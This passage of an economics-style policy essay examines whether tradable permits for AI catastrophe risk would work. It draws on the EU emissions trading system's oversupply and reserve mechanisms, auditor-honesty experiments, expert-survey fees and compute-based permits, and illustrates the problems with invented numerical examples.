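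A high price would not be reassuring either, because the price can be high even when the cap has no effect. Ellerman and Buchner remark that a market has no reason to exist if the cap is above business-as-usual emissions, unless the participants are badly informed about how the two compare. European traders were badly informed until the emissions reports of April 2006. For about ten months before that, they paid 20 to 30 euros for allowances that turned out to be plentiful. In a risk market, the price would depend on what traders expected the assessors to charge, whether or not the charge was accurate. A trader who was sure that the true risk was ten times the official figure could profit from that belief only if the assessors later agreed. The trader could not profit by betting on the catastrophe itself, since nobody could collect the winnings after human extinction.

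The market would also have very few traders. Thousands of European companies each knew something about their own emissions, and trading combined some of this knowledge in the price. With three developers, the price might reflect their bargaining more than the risk. A company with spare permits could refuse to sell to hold back a competitor, which would produce a high price even under a loose cap. European power companies were suspected of similar conduct in a market with over 11,000 installations, and economists with access to the trading records could neither prove it nor rule it out.

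### When the mistake is irreversible

Too many carbon allowances let more CO2 into the atmosphere than the regulator intended. A later, tighter cap can make up for most of that excess, but it can't undo an AI catastrophe. The EU, for example, withheld or invalidated billions of allowances after its second surplus, and each offset a tonne that the earlier cap had failed to prevent.

CO2 stays in the atmosphere for centuries, but a danger that has passed without harm leaves nothing behind. A commenter on *Risk Contracts* gives the example of driving to the cinema, where the driver runs a small risk on the way but has lost nothing once safely home. By this reasoning, a company that paid too little last year need not make an extra cut this year, and the regulator should charge it correctly from now on. This seems right for risks that have passed, but it does not apply if the danger persists,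 for example because the company's model is still running or somebody has stolen a copy.

Irreversibility also weakens the usual ways to keep companies honest. European companies paid a fine for each missing allowance. If a company understated a risk of extinction and the extinction happened, no court would be left to penalise it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes this as an extreme form of a familiar legal problem, in which the responsible party cannot pay for the damage it causes. The paper therefore proposes charging developers a fee in advance, based on a survey of experts, including the developers themselves.

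The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. This gives the experts a reason to answer honestly even if nobody ever learns the truth. But the method compares their answers only with one another, so it can't detect a mistake they all share. If they all honestly estimate a model's risk at a tenth of its true level, the developer will pay a tenth of what it should.

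### Would a loose cap do any harm?

A defender of risk caps could reply that a cap that doesn't bind is harmless if the risk is low, just as a speed limit of 130 does no harm on a road where nobody drives faster than 100. This argument works if the regulator set the cap at a level of risk it considers acceptable. A regulator that accepted 312 permits' worth of risk should be pleased if the true figure is 300.

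But the regulator in the example wanted a cut of one fifth and did not get it. The AI Futures Project based the 1 percent limit on what American companies might achieve while staying ahead of China, not on what level of risk is acceptable, and it calls a 1 percent risk enormously high. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the limit does not bind on average, but a one-in-four chance of losing control to AI is still high. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls a 10 percent chance of catastrophe unacceptable under most frameworks for managing risk, and its definition of catastrophe includes events far less severe than human extinction.

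The reply also assumes that somebody knows the risk is low. A regulator that sees spare permits and a price of zero can't tell whether the risk is really low or assessors have put it at half its true level. If it concludes that companies are safe, it may relax other rules or allow faster development. A loose cap could then leave people worse off than no cap, because without one there would be no official figure to rely on. This is more likely the more the government trusts the figure, and a regulator that doubted its own estimates would lose little.

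Another reply is that assessors would err on the high side. A catastrophe would be far worse than an unnecessary delay, so a careful assessor who is unsure between 0.1 and 1 percent should report close to 1 percent. *Risk Contracts* makes a similar point in response to critics who doubt that such risks can be measured. It argues that an upper bound is enough, and engineers use such calculations to decide how many backup components a rocket needs.

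If assessors overcharge, the cap becomes stricter than intended. With a correct baseline and a charge of 1.5 times the true risk, companies in the 300-permit example would need 450 permits but have only 240. They would have to cut their true risk by 47 percent, to 160, instead of by 20 percent. That would be expensive, but the cap would certainly have an effect.

Caution helps much less if the regulator also applies it to the baseline. If the baseline and the assessors' later estimates are both 1.5 times too high, the regulator issues 360 permits, companies need 450, and true risk falls to 240, as it would if both estimates were correct. If the baseline is too high but assessors later estimate the risk correctly, perhaps because they have learned more, companies need only 300 of the 360 permits and the cap has no effect. Overestimating risk therefore tightens the cap only when companies surrender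 permits, and loosens it when the regulator issues them, unless the regulator sets the total without reference to a baseline.

An upper bound also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. Commenters on *Risk Contracts* cite Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 although its models showed little risk. One adds that when a model sets the price of risk, people take less of the risk it includes and often more of the risk it leaves out. A developer that pays for every known weakness has a reason to move towards designs whose weaknesses the assessors haven't found yet.

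Finally, evidence from other fields suggests that assessors do not always err on the side of caution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with industrial plants in India. These plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and under that system the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. According to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, when the true share was 59 percent.

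AI assessors might behave better than the Indian auditors, who depended on the plants for their income, or the German banks, which estimated their own risks, because the AI Futures Project wants the government to appoint the assessors. But the sums at stake would be much larger, and a company can put pressure on an assessor without paying them if they need its cooperation to see its models. The researchers caught the Indian auditors because they were misreporting something that an instrument can measure. An AI assessor who reported 0.7 percent instead of 5.9 percent could defend the figure as a reasonable judgment.

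## What reserves and other corrections could do for a risk cap

When the EU corrected its oversupply, it already had verified emissions data and only had to change the number of allowances. A regulator of AI risk could copy the EU's methods, but it would have to apply them to charged risk, which may be far below the true risk.

The tests below are original reasoning with invented numbers, except where a source is named. As before, the companies impose 300 permits' worth of risk if nothing changes, and the regulator wants 240. In this example, removing the first permit's worth of risk costs 10 euros, the second 20, the third 30 and so on. The intended cut of 60 therefore costs about 18,000 euros, and a cap that works produces a permit price of 600 euros.

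| True risk after each correction (aim: 240) | Baseline 30% too high | Charge half the true risk | Both estimates 50% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 300 | 300 | 240 |
| Reserve alone | 300 | 300 | 240 |
| New baseline after a trial period | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Minimum price of €600 | 240 | 270 | 210 |
| Half as many permits, or double charges | 156 | 240 | 120 |

The last column shows the drawback of caution. The uncorrected cap already works there, so any figure below 240 means cuts that the regulator did not want.

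### A reserve for unused permits

Suppose assessors charge companies for half their true risk. The regulator issues 240 permits a year, companies surrender 150, and 90 remain unused. A reserve modelled on the EU's then withholds and cancels permits equal to 24 percent of the unused stock each year. (The example leaves out the EU's thresholds.)

| Year | Withheld | Issued | Surrendered | Unused at year end | True risk |
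|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 240 | 150 | 90 | 300 |
| 2 | 22 | 218 | 150 | 158 | 300 |
| 3 | 38 | 202 | 150 | 210 | 300 |
| 4 | 50 | 190 | 150 | 250 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 | 180 | 150 | 280 | 300 |
| Eventually | 90 | 150 | 150 | 375 | 300 |

The stock stops growing at 375 permits (90 ÷ 0.24), when the reserve withholds as many permits as companies leave unused. From then on, the regulator issues exactly what companies need, and they still hold two and a half years' supply. If the baseline is 30 percent too high, the yearly surplus is 12 permits and the stock levels off at 50. True risk again stays at 300, because a reserve on its own can absorb a surplus but never creates a shortage.

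That also requires the cap to fall. If the regulator lowers it by 10 permits a year, the stock peaks at about 200 in the fifth year and runs out in the thirteenth. True risk then drops to about 283, and to 220 a year later. Without the reserve, the first shortage would come in the twentieth year, so the reserve brings it forward by seven years, but the falling cap is the main cause. Thirteen years is far too slow for the AI Futures Project's example, in which the dangerous period lasts 18 months. Even if the regulator ran the same schedule monthly, the shortage would not arrive until month 13.

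A falling cap also has to withstand political pressure to slow its decline. The EU's cap now falls by 4.3 percent a year. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing this to 3.7 percent from 2031 and 1.7 percent from 2036, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026).

Traders might bid up the price of permits before the shortage. If they expected a permit to cost 1,000 euros in the thirteenth year and wanted a return of 8 percent a year, they would pay about 400 euros for one in the first year. A company charged for half its risk would then save 200 euros for each permit's worth it removed. The 20 cheapest cuts would be worth making at that price, and true risk would fall to about 280 straight away.

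The rise in the European carbon price in 2018 gives this idea some support. Borghesi, Pahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Market Stability Reserve in the EU Emissions Trading System*, find that the original 2015 version of the reserve, which cancelled no permits, had no substantial effect on the price. Surveys cited in *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019) found that market participants considered expected cancellations the main reason for the rise, although these would begin only in 2023. The study could not explain the rise by the usual drivers of the carbon price and raised the possibility that traders had overreacted. Those traders were looking five years ahead, but an AI developer that doubts its present products will exist in five years has little reason to save permits for the thirteenth year.

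A more basic problem is that the same 90 unused permits could also mean that companies have really halved their risk, and the reserve responds the same way in either case. With a cap falling by 10 permits a year, these companies must start cutting again in the thirteenth year, seven years earlier than without the reserve, although they have already done more than the regulator asked. This is a drawback of the reserve if the danger was smaller than the regulator thought.

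A small market makes this worse. If one of three developers saves 90 permits through better safety work, the reserve will eventually withhold 90 permits from the market. If the regulator spreads the loss evenly, that developer loses 30 permits. It recovers some of this loss because scarcity raises the value of the permits it keeps. In the much larger European market, a factory's own savings hardly affected its future allocation.

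A reserve also does nothing about a single dangerous model that assessors have rated too low. In the earlier example, assessors count only 40 percent of one company's risk, and the three companies need exactly the 240 permits issued, so there are no unused permits to trigger the reserve. Even a tighter cap would do little to reduce the dangerous model's risk. Its developer saves only 0.4 permits for each permit's worth of risk it removes, so the other two companies would make most of the cuts.

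Expectations can push the reserve in the wrong direction. Perino, Willner and colleagues, in *The EU ETS Market Stability Reserve*, warn that the reserve amplifies changes in demand that traders see coming, as in the earlier example of coal plants due to close. News of a safer training method would have the same effect, because companies would use their saved permits on riskier models now. If companies expect assessors to become stricter, they save permits, the reserve withholds more, and the shortage is deeper when the higher charges arrive. That deeper shortage might be welcome after years of undercharging.

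### A trial period and a new baseline

Europe's trial period produced the data for the next round of caps. A regulator of AI risk could also start with permits that expire at the end of a trial, and then calculate the next total from what assessors charged:

permits issued = (1 − intended cut) × yearly risk charged in the trial

This corrects a baseline that is too high the same way the Commission did. If assessors charged 300 permits a year and the regulator wants a 20 percent cut, it issues 240.

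It also makes the cap bind when the charges are too low. If assessors count half the risk, they charge 150 permits a year in the trial and the regulator issues 120. As in the earlier case with both estimates too low, the errors cancel and true risk falls to 240, although the official figure is 120.

For this to work, assessors have to miss the same share of the risk in both periods. If they count 50 percent of the risk in the trial and 40 percent afterwards, companies need only the 120 permits they have, and change nothing. Companies would have good reason to push for a higher count in the trial, because a high charge costs them almost nothing while permits are plentiful.

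Better assessment causes the opposite problem, a shortage of permits. If assessors learn after the trial to count all of the risk, companies need 300 permits but have only 120, so they have to cut true risk by 60 percent. The regulator would need to recalculate the total number of permits whenever the assessors changed their methods, perhaps by applying the old and new methods to the same models for a while.

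The expiry date is meant to stop companies from saving early permits for the most dangerous months, but it can also encourage haste. A company with 30 spare permits that expire in December has a reason to release a risky model that month instead of testing it until January.

The AI Futures Project recommends trying all of its proposals early, and suggests that the government could set up the checks before enforcing any limit. That would give assessors practice. But a trial on present models provides a poor baseline for much more capable ones, which pose most of the danger in Gan's scenario.

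If assessors overestimate risk by the same proportion throughout, the new baseline leaves true risk at the intended 240, so this correction adds no unwanted cuts. Companies that became safer during the trial bear the loss from an overestimate, because the permits they saved expire and their lower charges reduce the next total.

### A minimum price at auction

A minimum price of 600 euros gives companies a reason to reduce risk even when permits are plentiful. In the high-baseline case, they make every cut that costs up to 600 euros, which removes 60 permits' worth of risk. They then buy 240 of the 312 permits on offer, and the regulator keeps the rest. The correction is complete only because the regulator guessed the right price. It also requires the regulator to auction the permits.

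A minimum price has less effect when assessors charge companies too few permits for their risk. If assessors count half the risk, a company that removes one permit's worth of risk saves only half a permit, or 300 euros, so companies cut 30 permits' worth instead of 60. Doubling the minimum to 1,200 euros would restore the incentive, but a regulator that knew this was necessary could simply double the charges.

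Perino and colleagues and Borghesi and colleagues both favour adjusting the supply of carbon allowances according to their price instead of the number left unused. A price rule works in the same direction whether or not traders expected a change. In one simulation that Borghesi and colleagues review, a price collar (a minimum and a maximum price) achieved the same expected emissions as the original European reserve, with smaller price swings and a lower expected cost.

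The argument is weaker for risk permits, because a wrong charge distorts their price as well as the stock of unused permits. The maximum price would also be dangerous, because to enforce it the regulator would have to sell extra permits to anyone willing to pay, allowing any amount of additional risk at a fixed fee. A regulator worried about extinction would probably want only the minimum price.

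If both estimates are 50 percent too high, the minimum price makes companies spend too much on cutting risk. Removing one permit's worth of true risk saves a company 900 euros, so companies cut 90 permits' worth instead of 60 and spend about 41,000 euros instead of 18,000. The waste is limited because no company will pay more than 900 euros per permit's worth just because of the minimum price.

### Fewer permits or higher charges

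The regulator could also start with few permits and add more as the evidence improves. It can issue extra permits at any time, but taking them back from companies that have planned around them is much harder. If assessors count only half the risk, issuing 120 permits instead of 240 lowers the true risk to the intended 240. In the high-baseline case, half the planned total is 156 permits, which overcorrects but certainly binds.

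Another option is to charge developers for the upper bound of the assessors' range instead of the central estimate. If that doubles every charge, it has the same effect as halving the number of permits. The two differ only when assessors are more certain about some models than others. Suppose two models both have a central estimate of 10 permits, but the range is 5 to 15 for one and 1 to 100 for the other. The first developer surrenders 15 permits and the second 100. This could make the developer of a dangerous model surrender more permits when the central estimate is too low, as long as the assessors know how unsure they are. If they are too confident in a low estimate, the upper bound will also be too low.

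The second developer has a strong reason to provide evidence. It might bring the top of the range down from 100 to 30 by giving assessors better access and paying for more tests. It could also press assessors to report a narrower range when they have learned nothing new. A new safety method would start with a high charge because it has no track record, even if it works well.

Both corrections can become very expensive if the risk was overestimated. In the table's last column, true risk falls to 120, and companies spend about 163,000 euros on cuts instead of 18,000. Real ranges can be much wider. The top of Righetti's range for one kind of attack was 13 times the central estimate. If the central estimate were correct for every model but assessors counted 13 times as much risk, a cap meant to reduce risk by 20 percent would reduce it by 94 percent, which might amount to a ban.

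Gan calculates a comparable cost in lost services. In Gan's model, a regulator that promises a limit on monthly risk has to plan for the lowest productivity of safety research it cannot rule out, much as an assessor would charge the highest plausible risk. If that lowest productivity is 69 percent of the assumed level, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years under the workable policy. They get no services for the first two years, because safety research and development take all the computing power. If evidence rules out anything below the assumed level, the smallest loss under a policy of the same type is 4.1 percent. Better evidence would avoid about two thirds of the loss in this scenario.

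Delay also has a drawback that neither calculation includes. The AI Futures Project would relax its limit if China accelerated its AI development, so a regulator that began with very few permits might have to issue more for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Honest and independent estimates

Independent assessors would affect the charge directly. In the Indian experiment, Duflo and colleagues also tested a reform in which auditors were randomly assigned to plants, received a fixed fee from a common fund, and knew that someone would repeat some of their measurements. Auditors became more truthful, and the plants polluted less. An AI regulator could copy the first two changes, but the third is much harder because a second assessor can only estimate the probability of a catastrophe again, not measure it.

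If companies chose their own assessors, competition would probably lower the charges. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects something similar from insurers. They raise their prices when a new risk is uncertain, but lower them to win customers and collect data on losses. Trout would require the leading developers to buy large policies, of perhaps 2 billion dollars or more, that cover specific catastrophes. A single specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly, would then have its own money at stake, which would give it more reason to study the danger closely than an assessor who only gives an opinion. This works only for disasters that leave the insurer able to pay and claimants alive to be paid.

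Trout's earlier proposal, the fee based on a survey of experts, uses the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honesty. Suppose 100 experts have to say whether a certain kind of model carries a risk of 0.1 or 1 percent. They also predict how the others will answer. On average they expect 15 percent to choose the higher figure, but 30 percent do. Each answer then earns a score:

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

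The higher figure scores ln(30 ÷ 15), or 0.69, and the lower one scores ln(70 ÷ 85), or −0.19. The full method also rewards accurate predictions. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, so each expects their honest answer to be more common than predicted. This holds only if most of the others are honest too.

Developers would take part in the survey because they know most about their own models, but they want low fees. Trout suggests either making the reward for a good score much larger or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its fee. With the second method, developers could lower their fees only by agreeing with each other to understate the risk. Each would then gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and make sure that most respondents are independent experts. Developers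 also would not be allowed to run their own survey just before the official one, since respondents would then know which answers to expect.

The survey could correct charges that are low because somebody is lying, but not charges that are low because of a shared mistake. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. It would also be an imprecise way to identify one unusually dangerous model, because Trout recommends a fee based on computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. Two models of the same size would incur the same fee even if one were much more dangerous. Annual surveys would also lag behind fast progress. If the experts overestimated the risk, developers would pay too much, but they would get part of the money back because Trout would spend it on safety research that they help to choose.

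### Permits for computing power

Christoph's permits for computing power avoid much of this difficulty. The regulator would audit companies at random and raise penalties for repeated violations, so that complying costs less than cheating. Christoph acknowledges that companies might still split a large training run into several small ones that need no permits.

Metered records of data centres' past computing power largely solve the baseline problem, because companies can't easily inflate the starting point. A regulator still has to forecast growth, as the Commission did for emissions. The AI Futures Project also argues that bribery and favouritism are easier to detect when a rule concerns a quantity, such as computing power, than when it depends on an assessor's judgment.

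The charge, however, now has two parts:

permits needed = computing power × multiplier

true risk = computing power × danger per unit

The share of true risk that a company pays for is therefore the multiplier divided by the danger per unit. Suppose both start at 1. If better algorithms then double the danger per unit and evaluators don't change the multiplier, companies pay for half their risk. Every meter is still correct, but the uncertainty is now about what the multiplier should be.

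*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives several reasons to expect such errors. Algorithms improve so quickly that limits on computing power may need very frequent updates. Companies are also shifting computing power from training models to running them, and the amount used in training is a poor guide to how people will use a model. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a tradable limit on the computing power used to run AI for consumers and deliberately leaves out training, which is nearly the reverse of Christoph's scheme. The proposal is meant to improve efficiency, not to prevent catastrophes. Neither limit would cover a finished model that a company runs internally for its own research, the kind of use in which METR looked for rogue deployments.

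A fixed multiplier would remove the evaluators' judgment, but also the reward for safety. Suppose two companies each use 100 units, and one pays for monitoring that halves the danger. Without a variable multiplier, both still need 100 permits. Trout makes the same distinction for insurance, where prices based on a company's size and other easily checked facts can limit how much of a risky activity it does, but do little to make it more careful.

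As a compromise, evaluators could be allowed to raise the multiplier above 1 but not to lower it below 1. A mistaken or compliant evaluator could then do less damage, but careful companies would lose the benefit of a lower multiplier. Both the California report and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommend using computing power more modestly, as a first filter for finding models that need a closer look.

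If AI turns out to be less dangerous than the regulator feared, how much Christoph's scheme restricts training also depends on the evaluators. Suppose companies want to use 300 units and the regulator issues 240 permits. If evaluators set the multiplier at 0.5, the permits cover 480 units and companies can do all the training they planned. If evaluators fail to recognise that the models are safe and keep the multiplier at 1, companies have to give up a fifth of their planned training for very little gain in safety.
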